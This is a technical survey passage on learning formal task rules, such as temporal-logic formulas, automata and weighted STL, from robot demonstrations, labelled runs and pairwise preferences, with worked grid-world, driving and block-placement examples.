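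Most of this tree is redundant. Once the robot has touched lava, the rule is broken and no later move matters. Two histories that leave the robot on the same tile, equally wet and with the same time remaining, have the same possible futures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remove every node whose branches all lead to the same result, and merge identical subtrees. The smoothed maximum of k equal values α is α + ln k, so the recursion adds ln k for each removed decision node with k actions.

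To avoid building the whole tree first, they write each action and each chance outcome as bits. A slip with probability 1/32, for example, corresponds to five fair coin flips that all come up heads. Whether the run satisfies φ is then a yes-or-no function of those bits, and software for binary decision diagrams can build the compressed graph directly by combining smaller graphs.

The size of the diagram grows at most linearly with the number of time steps. The bound also includes the number of world states, the number of actions, the number of states a monitor needs to check the formula, and 2^q for q coin flips per step. In the worst case, the diagram therefore becomes large when probabilities are finely graded, which requires more coin flips, or when a room has many movable objects, each of which multiplies the number of world states.

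### One failed run among six

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on an 8×8 grid where the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32. The task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off first if wet. The learner received six unlabelled runs, one of which failed because the robot slipped too often to dry off in time. The table gives the log-likelihood of the six runs relative to random actions under eight candidate rules.

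| Rule | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 |
| avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| avoid lava, and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| all three | 577 | 27 |

The full task is about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely as the next most likely candidate. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build. A plain table over time steps, tiles and actions would need 2,560 entries for each monitor state.

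"Avoid lava" alone scores far below random behaviour, although apparently no run entered the lava. The first model can't give a negative score to a rule that no run broke. Someone who cared only about lava would keep well away from it, but the demonstrators presumably passed close by on their way to recharge. A search that tested the three clauses separately would therefore have discarded two of them.

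A second test used a single run that failed at the task, with d fixed at 0.9. The causal model made the full task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or "true". The first model gave the three non-trivial rules relative log-likelihoods of −3.17, −2.83 and −3.16, so the full task came last and "true" won. It could hardly do otherwise, because a violated formula gets the factor (1 − d)/(1 − r), which is smallest for the strictest formula. (With d = 0.9 the natural logarithm of this factor can't fall below −2.3, so the published figures are probably base-2 logarithms.)

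### Letting surprising choices suggest new rules

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the eight rules by hand and left open how a program should find candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, propose a method, DISS for short, which searches over all deterministic finite automata. (This is Ameesh Shah, not the Ankit Shah of the dinner-table experiments.)

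DISS looks for the automaton with the lowest energy, which is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down plus the surprise of the demonstrations, −ln P(demonstrations | φ). It repeats four steps:

1. A SAT-based learner proposes a small automaton that fits the current list of labelled traces, which is empty at the start.
2. The causal model predicts what a person with this goal would do, and DISS calculates how the surprise would change if departing from the demonstration at each point became more or less valuable.
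3. If a departure looks too attractive, DISS generates a trace that departs there and that the automaton accepts, and labels it "rejected". If the departure looks too unattractive, DISS generates a trace that the automaton rejects and labels it "accepted".
4. DISS adds the new label to the list and returns to step 1. It sometimes keeps a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it goes back to one of the best found so far.

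In the grid world, the first useful guess is "avoid lava and recharge". Under this rule, a robot that slips into water and then walks to a drying tile is surprising, because there is a shorter route to the recharging tile. DISS labels the shorter route "rejected", so the next automaton must tell the two routes apart, and the simplest difference between them is the drying tile.

No person has judged these traces, so some labels may be wrong. A new label replaces an old one if they conflict. Mistakes are more likely when two actions have the same effect, because DISS can then reject a trace that is equivalent to the demonstration. A modified version treats actions as interchangeable until a candidate rule gives them different values.

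The experiments used a planning horizon of 15 steps. In the first, DISS received two complete runs and had to infer the whole task. In the second, it received only the unfinished run in which the robot fell into the water, but was given the rules about lava and recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues compared it with a search through automata in order of size and with a version of DISS that picked departure points at random. For the same number of sampled automata, DISS found much more probable automata than either alternative. In the second experiment it needed fewer than six rounds. DISS also ran faster, taking 542 seconds in the first experiment, compared with 617 for the ordered search and 764 for the random version. In the second, the times were 353, 820 and 464 seconds.

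The two best automata required drying between water and recharging. They differed from the true rule mainly on traces that the layout and the short horizon made almost impossible to tell apart.

### Smaller automata, language and raw states

A single automaton that encodes several rules is hard to read, and for two independent ordering rules even the smallest can have nine states. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, replaced DISS's learner with one that returns several small automata, all of which must accept a trace. This preference for small automata helped on the same grid world because the task consisted of small, separate rules. The new learner recovered the task exactly in a similar time, whereas the single automaton had allowed a sequence of tiles that the task forbids.

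Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, added a written description of the task to the demonstrations. Whenever two small automata fit the current labels, the learner picks a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks a language model whether the task allows it. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the learner ignores "unsure". DISS then supplies labels from the demonstrations.

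The experiment used the recharging task, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. When DISS asked the model no questions, it did not reach the energy of the true automaton within the allowed rounds. With more questions it usually got closer, and many runs found the exact rule. Letting the model answer "unsure" also helped, because otherwise it invented answers about cases that the description didn't cover. Even with all the rules written out, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. This may be partly due to the weakness of the model, which checks only one rule per trace before answering in the printed exchange. The researchers also report that asking the model for a whole automaton gave nearly random results, which may not hold for newer models.

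When the description left out the rule about water, the demonstrations largely made up for the omission, as long as the learner asked only about traces that distinguished between its remaining candidates. Angluin's classic method for learning automata also asks about other traces, and it did worse in this case because each unnecessary question was another chance for a wrong answer.

More recent work infers reward machines, which are automata that give a reward at each transition instead of a single verdict at the end. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers them from incomplete information about the agent's policy. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also drops the assumption of a given labelling function. Its learner receives only raw states and information about the policy, and the paper shows which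 trajectories are sufficient to recover the machine. An active version queries extensions of particular trajectories, which reduces the data it needs. So far the experiments use grid worlds, as in nearly all of the maximum-entropy work.

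## Learning thresholds and time limits for continuous motion

In a grid world, a robot is either on a lava tile or not, whereas a real arm has a speed and a position at every instant. Rules about the arm's motion usually include numerical limits on speed, distance or time, and the learner has to find these numbers as well as the structure of the formula.

### Why any high enough limit fits

A parametric STL template is an STL formula in which letters replace some of the thresholds or time limits. For example, "Whenever the arm is near a person, keep its speed at or below c" becomes G(near → speed ≤ c), and the learner has to choose c. Suppose a person guides the arm past someone three times, with peak speeds of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.35 metres per second. Every c of at least 0.38 fits all three runs, and the second run violates the formula for any smaller c. Without a rejected run, c has no upper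 limit, so c = 100 also fits.

Choosing the formula with the highest robustness makes this worse. While the arm is near the person, the smallest margin in the three runs is c − 0.38, which is 0.62 for c = 1 and 99.62 for c = 100. A learner that maximises the margin therefore selects the largest, and least useful, limit available.

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx* (2017), look for tight formulas instead. A formula is ε-tight if every observed run satisfies it, but at least one run would violate it after some change of at most ε to its numbers. With ε = 0.01, c must be at least 0.38 and below 0.39. (With several numbers the definition is weaker than it sounds, because one tight number is enough. "Speed at most 0.38 and distance at least −100" would pass.)

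To find tight values, TeLEx replaces the robustness r of each comparison with the score

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The score is negative when the run violates the comparison and zero at the boundary. It peaks at a small positive margin, roughly ln β/β, then falls towards zero. The program chooses the numbers that maximise the lowest score over all runs. Because P is smooth, the program can follow its gradient. In tests with up to 24 unknown numbers, this made the search 30 to 100 times as fast as a gradient-free method.

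The constant β controls how tight the result is, and its effect depends on the units. If each run is reduced to its peak speed, β = 20 gives a limit of about 0.50 metres per second. With the same speeds in centimetres per second, the same β gives a limit of 38.0 centimetres per second, or 0.38 metres per second.

Time limits add another choice, because more than one pair of distance and time can fit a demonstration tightly. In the table example, the plate was 30, 12, 0.4 and 0.4 centimetres from its place at seconds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The template F[0,T](e ≤ d) fits tightly as "within 12 centimetres by second 1" and also as "within 0.4 centimetres by second 2". In TeLEx, the user has to set a second constant, γ, which controls how strongly the method prefers short intervals for F and long ones for G.

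### What one fast run does to the limit

Jha and colleagues also tried TeLEx on 221 seconds of real driving from a public data set. For the template "whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction, the speed is at most a", TeLEx returned a = 22.01 after about nine seconds. The remaining margin was 0.004, so the threshold is roughly the highest speed during a sharp turn on that one trip. The researchers suggest enforcing such rules on autonomous cars, but we can't tell from the data whether the driver would have considered 23 too fast.

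A tight limit depends only on the most extreme run. If the person hurries once and reaches 0.90 metres per second, c rises to 0.90, whatever the speeds in the three careful runs. Further demonstrations can raise the limit but never lower it. Without any outlier, the limit is probably too strict. If careful runs vary at random, each of four runs is equally likely to be the fastest, so a fourth careful run exceeds a limit learned from the first three with probability 1/4.

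The numerical search can also fail. In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026), TeLEx received three templates and 20 trajectories that passed an obstacle, ten on each side. The third template split the trajectory into two parts at an unknown time and confined each part to a box. None of the 20 trajectories satisfied the formula TeLEx returned. TeLEx guarantees a fit only if the optimiser finds parameter values with a non-negative score, and here it evidently did not. Checking the formula against the trajectories it was learned from catches this failure.

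### Searching for the structure

TeLEx needs a person to write the template. Most methods that also search for the structure use rejected runs, so maximising robustness makes sense again. If the fastest accepted run peaks at 0.38 and the slowest rejected run at 0.62, any c between those values separates the two groups, and c = 0.50 gives the widest margin on both sides.

One approach orders the templates by strictness. For any c, "always at or below c" implies "at some point at or below c" over the same interval, so the first template is stricter. The learner moves through this order, fits each template's numbers by numerical search, and lengthens the formula only if the best fit still misclassifies runs.

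Decision-tree methods, such as the one Bombara and colleagues published in 2016, avoid searching over long formulas. The learner starts with a short list of simple templates, such as G[a,b](x ≤ c) and F[a,b](x ≤ c). It picks the template and numbers that best separate accepted from rejected runs, splits the runs by whether they satisfy the resulting formula, and repeats this on each group. Suppose "speed always at most 0.5" removes every rejected run except a slow one that came too close to the centrepiece. The next test, "distance always at least 5 centimetres", removes that run, so the branch leading to the accepted runs gives the conjunction of the two tests. Because the learner picks the best test at each step without looking ahead, the final formula may be longer than necessary.

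A third approach treats the whole task as optimisation. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026), which concerns telecommunications data, multiplies each run's robustness by +1 or −1 according to its label, so the product is positive when the formula classifies the run correctly. The learner minimises a loss based on this product. A formula's numbers vary continuously but its structure doesn't, since there is no formula halfway between G and F. The paper therefore uses a parameterised template from which the learner constructs the formula.

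### A detour as evidence of a rule

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) also consider what else the person could have done, which tightness and classification leave out. In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, they assume that the demonstrator follows the rule while keeping some quantity low, such as path length. If the person passed up a path with a lower value, the rule probably forbids that path. The method therefore doesn't need anyone to demonstrate a violation, which could mean dropping something fragile. The article extends their 2020 conference paper, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*.

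The learner knows how many atomic propositions there are, but not where each one is true. In the experiments, each proposition holds inside a box with unknown edges, for example a box of gripper positions. To find the edges, Chou and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a path must meet if no small change can make it cheaper. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes against the cost. The conditions are:

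- the path satisfies every constraint;
- no multiplier for an inequality constraint is negative;
- such a multiplier can be positive only where the path touches that constraint's boundary;
- at every point of the path, the pull of the cost and the push of the constraints cancel out.

Here the learner is given a path and searches for constraints that would make it optimal, which is the reverse of finding a path under known constraints, as a motion planner does.

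Suppose an arm moves from (0,0) through (1,1) to (2,0), and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. This path has a cost of 4, while a straight one would have a cost of 2. Lowering the middle point would reduce the cost, so some constraint must prevent it. The optimality conditions hold if a forbidden box has its top edge at height 1, with a multiplier of 4. The path gives no evidence of an upper limit, because raising the point would increase the cost anyway. A template with bounds on both sides, fitted tightly to the path, would also have added "height at most 1". Chou and colleagues make a similar objection to TeLEx, arguing that tightness may not be the most informative criterion when people are pursuing a goal.

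The other edges of the box remain unknown, so the learner checks individual points. A point is guaranteed to be inside if every box consistent with the demonstrations contains it. A robot that relies only on guaranteed points satisfies the formula whichever consistent box is the true one, provided that the structure of the formula is right.

Because real demonstrations are not exactly optimal, the learner turns the last two conditions into penalties and looks for the boxes that violate them least. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such programs, though they may be slow.

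### Ruling out formulas that allow a cheaper path

These conditions concern small changes to a path, so they do little to determine the formula's structure. Suppose the gripper visits the plate rack and then the bowl shelf. Both "visit the rack or the shelf" and the trivial formula "true" hold for this run. Chou and colleagues rule out such formulas with a condition they call spec-optimality. If the person could have shortened the path by skipping a visit, then skipping it must violate the formula. Skipping the rack would shorten the path and still satisfy "visit the rack or the shelf", so this formula can't explain the run. A stricter version considers several such changes at once and rules out more formulas. Chou and colleagues prove that a globally optimal demonstration satisfies every version of the condition for the demonstrator's actual formula.

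Spec-optimality still can't distinguish "visit both, in any order" from "visit the rack first", because both formulas require both visits. Comparing whole paths sometimes can. If the rack is nearer, going there first gives the shortest path under either formula, so the run is no evidence for an ordering. If the shelf is nearer and the person still goes to the rack first, the run suggests an ordering, because "any order" would have allowed a shorter path. In the cupboard example, comparing paths would therefore avoid mistaking a habit for a rule when the habit saves steps, but not when it adds them.

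The algorithm makes this comparison by searching for counterexamples. It assumes that each demonstration has a cost of at most 1 + δ times the optimum, for a known δ.

1. A solver proposes a formula with n nodes, using the graph encoding of Neider and Gavran, together with boxes for the propositions. The proposal must account for the demonstrations and reject every path on a list of forbidden ones, which is empty at first.
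2. For each demonstration, a planner looks for a path that satisfies the proposal and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.
3. If it finds one, the true rule must forbid that path, since otherwise the demonstration would have been too expensive. The path goes on the list, and the solver tries again.
4. If it finds none for any demonstration, the algorithm returns the proposal. If the solver has no proposal left at this size, n goes up by one.

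For example, if a demonstration costs 12 and δ is 0.2, the true rule must forbid every path that costs less than 10. A formula that allows a path of cost 9 is rejected, but one whose cheapest path costs 10.5 is kept. A larger δ rules out fewer wrong formulas.

Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if one exists, though the true rule may be longer. They tested the method in simulation on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor, and report that it outperformed other methods that learn from positive examples. The 2020 paper includes a comparison with TeLEx. The 2021 article adds an experiment in which a physical arm learns to put soup in an open box, deliver it without tilting it, and then deliver a box of crackers to another place.

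The main weakness is the method's reliance on an assumed cost function. If the cost function includes only distance, but the person also avoids stretching a stiff shoulder, the learner will infer a forbidden region to explain the resulting detour. People also leave some clearance around a vase, and the learned region will include that clearance unless the cost function accounts for this preference. The method can learn some parameters of the cost function along with the formula, but the search may then never terminate, according to the 2020 paper. Having few demonstrations can also lead to errors. In one test with a single demonstration, the learner swapped the labels of the regions.

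### Where people put things in a box

People often describe where objects go without using numbers. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) uses a logic called PARCC, whose basic statements are about contact and compass directions between classes of objects. A statement can require every blue block to be north of every red one, or every blue block to touch another blue block. STL could express both requirements, but only with long inequalities over coordinates and with time bounds that a finished arrangement doesn't need.

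The learner first lists the "or" combinations of such statements that hold in every demonstration. It then estimates how often a randomly placed object would satisfy each one, and multiplies these estimates over all the relevant objects in the demonstrations. If the product is below 0.05, the learner infers that the person intended the rule. With 24 relevant blocks, it accepts even a rule that 88% of randomly placed blocks would satisfy. The maximum-entropy models use random satisfaction rates in a similar way.

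In the study, 35 participants each saw eight computer-generated arrangements of red, green and blue blocks in a box, all following the same 12 rules, and then made eight of their own using the patterns they had noticed. They described the patterns in their own words and, after an introduction to PARCC, wrote them as a formula. The table shows how many participants' responses contained the original rules.

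| Rules | Inferred from arrangements | Written formula | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of each colour relative to the others | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| Each block touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Each block sits in a corner formed by other objects | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| Each block is inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

The last row shows that most participants kept the blocks in the box, but almost none of them mentioned it. A robot that relied only on their descriptions could have put the blocks on the table beside the box.

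Participants also rated two new arrangements, one generated from the inferred formula and one from the formula they had written. They agreed that the inferred formula's arrangement matched their own patterns (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸) and disagreed that the other did (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷). However, the inferred formula's arrangement was always on the left, and the participants had only just learned the notation. For 15 of the participants, the learner estimated chance from arrangements that other people had made without instructions, not from random placements. Their ratings of the inferred formula's arrangement did not differ significantly from those of the other 20 (p = 0.87), though a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

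The table counts only the 12 intended rules, not the unintended ones the learner added. For each participant, the learner checked about 49,000 formulas against the eight arrangements and applied the 0.05 cut-off only to those that held in all of them. With so many candidates, some accidental patterns may have passed both steps. These would not show up in the ratings, because following an accidental rule that held in all eight arrangements makes a new arrangement look more like the participant's own. The intended patterns also came from the experimenters, so the study shows that the learner can recover a rule people have copied, which may be easier than recovering one they made up themselves.

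## Learning from comparisons between two behaviours

A comparison ranks two runs, so it can distinguish between two correct runs or two failures, which would get the same label if each were marked accept or reject. But it does not show the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable runs.

Suppose a robot lays the table twice and the person says, "I prefer A to B." In run A the plate goes down before the bowl and the arm stays well clear of the centrepiece. The remark could have several causes:

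- Run B placed the bowl first, which breaks a rule.
- Run B left out the napkin. The person would have liked one but accepts the table without it, so B meets fewer wishes.
- Run B did everything that A did, only less smoothly, and A is nicer to watch.

A learner that searches for rules may infer that a missing napkin or jerky movement is forbidden, while one that searches for preferences may infer that the order of the pieces can be traded against smoothness.

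To infer anything about the rule from preferences, the learner must assume some link between the two. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023), Ameesh Shah (who also worked on DISS), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the person never prefers a run that breaks the rule to one that follows it. "I prefer A to B" then eliminates only the formulas that accept B and reject A. If the person prefers a plate-first run to a bowl-first run, this eliminates "bowl first" but leaves "plate first" and "any order". No comparison can eliminate "true", which accepts both runs, or "false", which rejects both, so the learner needs labels to rule those out.

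People sometimes prefer to break a rule. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, mention drivers who would rather roll through a stop sign than stop completely. Under Shah's assumption, this preference shows that if the rule allows full stops, it also allows rolling ones. Karagulle and colleagues conclude instead that the rule stands and the car should disregard the preference. The comparisons alone can't determine which conclusion is right, because that depends on whether the person has the authority to set the rule, as they do at their own table but not on a public road.

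### Choices that vary from one time to the next

People who answer the same question twice do not always give the same answer, especially when the two behaviours are similar. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to describe this. It gives each behaviour s a utility u(s), a number for how much the person likes it, and sets

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The probability that a person chooses one behaviour over the other depends only on how much higher its utility is. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The utility is usually a weighted sum of features, such as speed and smoothness, and the learner picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

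Because a utility is a single number, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking a rule. If an illegal stop lowers utility by 3 and the added comfort raises it by 4, the model predicts the person will choose the illegal stop 73% of the time. The prediction may be accurate, but a car shouldn't act on that preference. The model also assumes that any two behaviours are comparable, so it can't represent someone who is unable to compare them. Weighted temporal logic addresses the first problem, and preference automata address the second.

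### Keeping the rule and learning its weights

Weighted STL attaches a positive weight to each part of an STL formula, and to each time step inside its temporal operators. To score a signal, the program computes robustness as before, but multiplies each part's robustness by its weight before taking a minimum or maximum. For a conjunction of two parts, the score is min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂).

Suppose the rule requires the arm to stay clear of the centrepiece and finish before a deadline. Run A clears the centrepiece by 1 centimetre and finishes 4 seconds early, while run B clears it by 2 centimetres and finishes 2 seconds early.

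| Weights | Run A, margins (1, 4) | Run B, margins (2, 2) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | min(1, 4) = 1 | min(2, 2) = 2 | B |
| (4, 1) | min(4, 4) = 4 | min(8, 2) = 2 | A |

If the person prefers A, the learner can therefore move from weights (1, 1) to (4, 1). Both runs satisfy the rule whatever the weights, so all four scores are positive. A run that touches the centrepiece but finishes very early, with margins (−1, 100), scores −w₁. This is negative for every positive weight, so the run always ranks below A and B.

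For any formula, the weighted score has the same sign as the ordinary robustness, because multiplying by a positive weight does not change a sign, a minimum is positive exactly when all its terms are, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one term is. No choice of positive weights can therefore rank a violation above a run that satisfies the rule.

The weights are easy to misread because a higher weight doesn't always make a part matter more. When a run satisfies a conjunction, raising a part's weight makes that part less likely to be the minimum, so its margin matters less. This is why raising the first weight from 1 to 4 helped run A, which has the smaller first margin. When a run violates the part, a higher weight makes the violation count for more.

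Karagulle and colleagues start from a known traffic rule and look for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number doesn't change any comparison, so they only search weights of at most 1. Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best one. Another method follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score.

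Rules about stopping need a small change first. "The speed is zero" means v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, so its robustness is never above 0. Every car that stops correctly would score 0, and no weights could rank one above another. Karagulle and colleagues replace this condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car stands still and −∞ when it moves, so that the ranking depends on the margins of the other parts of the rule.

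In their study, eight participants aged 25 to 35 watched pairs of simulated drives towards a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing and chose the drive they preferred in each pair. There were 50 pairs per scenario, and every drive obeyed the rule. For each person, the learner trained on 35 pairs and predicted the choices for the other 15, over ten random splits. The table shows the average share of correct predictions.

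| Scenario | Weighted STL, random search | Weighted STL, gradient | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4% | too slow to finish | 88.4% | 88.7% |

The support vector machine (a general-purpose classifier) and the Bradley–Terry model both used the frequencies in the car's motion and the ordinary robustness as features. With eight participants, differences of one to three points are too small to rank the methods, but weighted STL apparently loses little accuracy by keeping the rule fixed. All the methods predicted worse for participants who changed their answers when asked the same questions again.

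The safety comparison used simulated choices and data from only one participant. Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 drives that broke the stop-sign rule, paired each with a legal drive, and counted the legal one as preferred. After training on legal drives only, the Bradley–Terry model picked the legal drive in 40% of these pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. With 50 such pairs added to the training data, these rates rose to 87% and 100%. Weighted STL scored 100% both times, which the argument about signs guarantees, so the test is informative only about the other two methods. Before the pairs were added, those methods had been trained only on the participant's preferences among legal drives, which gave them little basis for ranking legal drives above illegal ones.

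In this method an expert provides the rule, but the next section describes another user study, where people's choices are used to revise their own traffic rules.

### Searching for the best weights

Random search may miss the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which a solver can in principle solve to a proven optimum. But weights in nested parts of a formula multiply one another, and a linear program allows only sums. Logarithms turn products into sums and preserve order, so each minimum and maximum still selects the same part. However, logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, and the calculation can involve negative values even for a run that satisfies the rule.

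Karagulle and colleagues therefore first remove the parts of the calculation that cannot affect the result. Take the formula F[3,5](0 ≤ σ ≤ 5), and suppose the signal σ is −1, 4 and 2 at times 3, 4 and 5. The margin at each time is the smaller of σ and 5 − σ, which gives −1, 1 and 2. F takes the maximum, 2. The program drops the value at time 3 because it is negative and can't be the maximum, whatever its weight. Repeating this from the whole formula down to its basic statements leaves only values with the same sign as the result. For a run that violates the rule, these values are all negative, so the program uses the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

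After this pruning, the constraints are linear in the logarithms of the weights. Binary variables indicate which part attains each minimum or maximum.

The first test used synthetic preferences. A simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, then reach a third, while avoiding an unsafe area. Karagulle and colleagues generated ten trajectories, formed five pairs, and learned weights from three sets of answers: an original set, the same set with one answer reversed, and the same set with all answers reversed. The planner produced a different trajectory for each set. They present this as responsiveness to small changes in preference, but it also means that one mistaken answer out of five could change the robot's path.

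The second test used Formula 1 race rankings from Monza, so it involved no human preferences. A ranking of 20 cars gives 190 pairs. The formula had clauses for laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. Its limits were loose, for example a lap time of at most 150 seconds, so the ranking came mostly from the margins by which cars met them. The learner trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and predicted the order in 2025. The table shows the percentage of pairs it ordered correctly.

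| Cars and formula | Random search: training | Random search: 2025 | Solver: training | Solver: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers, full formula | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Finishers, no lap times | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and stopped after four hours, before proving its answer optimal. It always fitted the training races better than random search. On the 2025 race it beat random search in only one of the four cases, by 6.5 points, where the random search results had a standard deviation of 10.4. In the last case it overfitted badly. With three races to learn from, better optimisation did not reliably give better predictions.

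### Rankings that no weights can produce

The formula may also be unable to express a person's ranking, whatever its weights. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) call a formula rank-realizable over a set of behaviours if, for every possible ranking of the set, some choice of weights produces that ranking.

Their example is the formula (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) and four behaviours with margins (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). On a logarithmic scale, these are evenly spaced along a line, from a large margin in x to a large margin in y. Choosing the weights sets a point on this line, and behaviours closer to that point score higher. No choice of weights can therefore rank both extremes above both middle behaviours, so the formula can't represent a person who dislikes compromises.

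Weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings. Karagulle and colleagues list seven, but they include two that no weights can produce and omit one that some weights can.

Writing the formula twice, as φ ∨ φ, leaves its meaning unchanged but gives each copy its own weights. The score is then the larger of the two copies' scores, and all 24 rankings become possible. Writing φ ∧ φ also adds weights but allows no new rankings. Two formulas that accept the same behaviours can therefore differ in which preferences they can express, and the number of weights does not determine this. Repetition also makes the learned weights harder to interpret, because the two copies state the same requirement with different weights.

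To test larger cases, Karagulle and colleagues look for weights that give every behaviour a score of exactly 1, with each score coming from a different basic statement or time step. A small change to one weight then raises or lowers one behaviour's score without changing the others, so every ranking is possible. If no such weights exist, the test is inconclusive.

For the robot navigation rule, the test was inconclusive on a set of 12 similar trajectories. The program also found 45 signals for this rule that can be ranked in any order by choosing suitable weights, but it did not require them to be movements the robot could make.

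Some rankings are impossible by design, because every safe behaviour must come before every unsafe one. With three safe and three unsafe behaviours, weights can therefore produce at most 3! · 3! = 36 of the 720 rankings. Other rankings are ruled out unintentionally, which makes the driving results harder to interpret. When a learned formula predicts 77% of a participant's choices, the errors may come from inconsistent answers, a poor search, or an order that the formula can't express.

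### Learning the goals and their order together

Weighted STL needs somebody to write the rule first. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn both the goals and the order of preference between them. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids, and its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

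- best: tulips first, then at least one other type;
- in between: two types, starting with daisies or orchids;
- also in between: only tulips;
- worst: nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

The supervisor considers the two middle outcomes incomparable, which is different from liking them equally. If two outcomes are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, but this need not hold if they are incomparable. A relation that allows incomparable outcomes is a partial order, and no single utility number can represent it.

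Rahmani and Fu represent preferences between traces with a preference automaton. It reads a trace like an ordinary deterministic finite automaton, but each state has a rank instead of being accepting or rejecting, and the ranks are partially ordered. The learner receives pairs of traces, with each pair labelled "better", "equally good" or "incomparable". Finding the smallest automaton that fits these labels is NP-complete, because ordinary automaton learning is the special case with two ranks.

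Their algorithm does not search for the smallest automaton directly:

1. It puts traces that the person called equally good into the same group, including traces linked through a chain of such answers. Each group becomes a rank.
2. It places one group above another if the person preferred some trace in the first to some trace in the second, and adds the orderings that follow from these.
3. It builds a tree with a state for every beginning of every trace in the data. States where a trace ends get that trace's rank, and the others have none.
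4. It goes through the states from the shortest beginnings to the longest and tries to merge each with an earlier one. A merge may force others, since an automaton can have only one next state for each event. If two states with different ranks would have to merge, the algorithm undoes the attempt.

With little data, the merging generalises too far. Suppose the learner receives a single comparison, in which "plate, then bowl" is preferred to "bowl, then plate". If the algorithm processes events in alphabetical order, it returns a two-state automaton that ranks runs only by their last event. Runs that end with the plate rank lower, and all others rank equally high, including a run in which the robot does nothing.

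Rahmani and Fu prove that the algorithm returns the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one, in polynomial time, if the data meet four conditions:

- the beginnings of the traces cover every transition of the true automaton;
- for any two beginnings that should lead to different states, some common continuation reveals the difference through a comparison;
- at least one trace ends in every state;
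- for every pair of traces in the data, the correct relation follows from the answers.

A user can't check these conditions without already knowing the true automaton. The experiments met them by using a large number of comparisons, computed from the bee's known preference automaton rather than collected from people. When each trace was compared with half of the others, the algorithm recovered the automaton from 3 of 10 samples of 100 traces, 9 of 10 samples of 200, and all 10 samples of 700. Even 200 traces require roughly 10,000 comparisons, whereas Karagulle and colleagues found in their driving study that 50 could already overwhelm people.

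The answers also contained no mistakes. One wrong "equally good" answer can merge two whole groups into a single rank, and the algorithm has no step for detecting this. Rahmani and Fu propose future work on learners that choose which pairs to ask about.

### Combining comparisons with labels

Shah and colleagues let the learner choose its questions and request either labels or comparisons. Comparisons reduce the number of labels needed when the person can rank all the runs. Suppose 15 runs have a strict order, with the acceptable ones at the top. Labelling every run would take 15 labels. If the person sorts the runs first, binary search can find the cut-off with four labels, but the sorting takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case.

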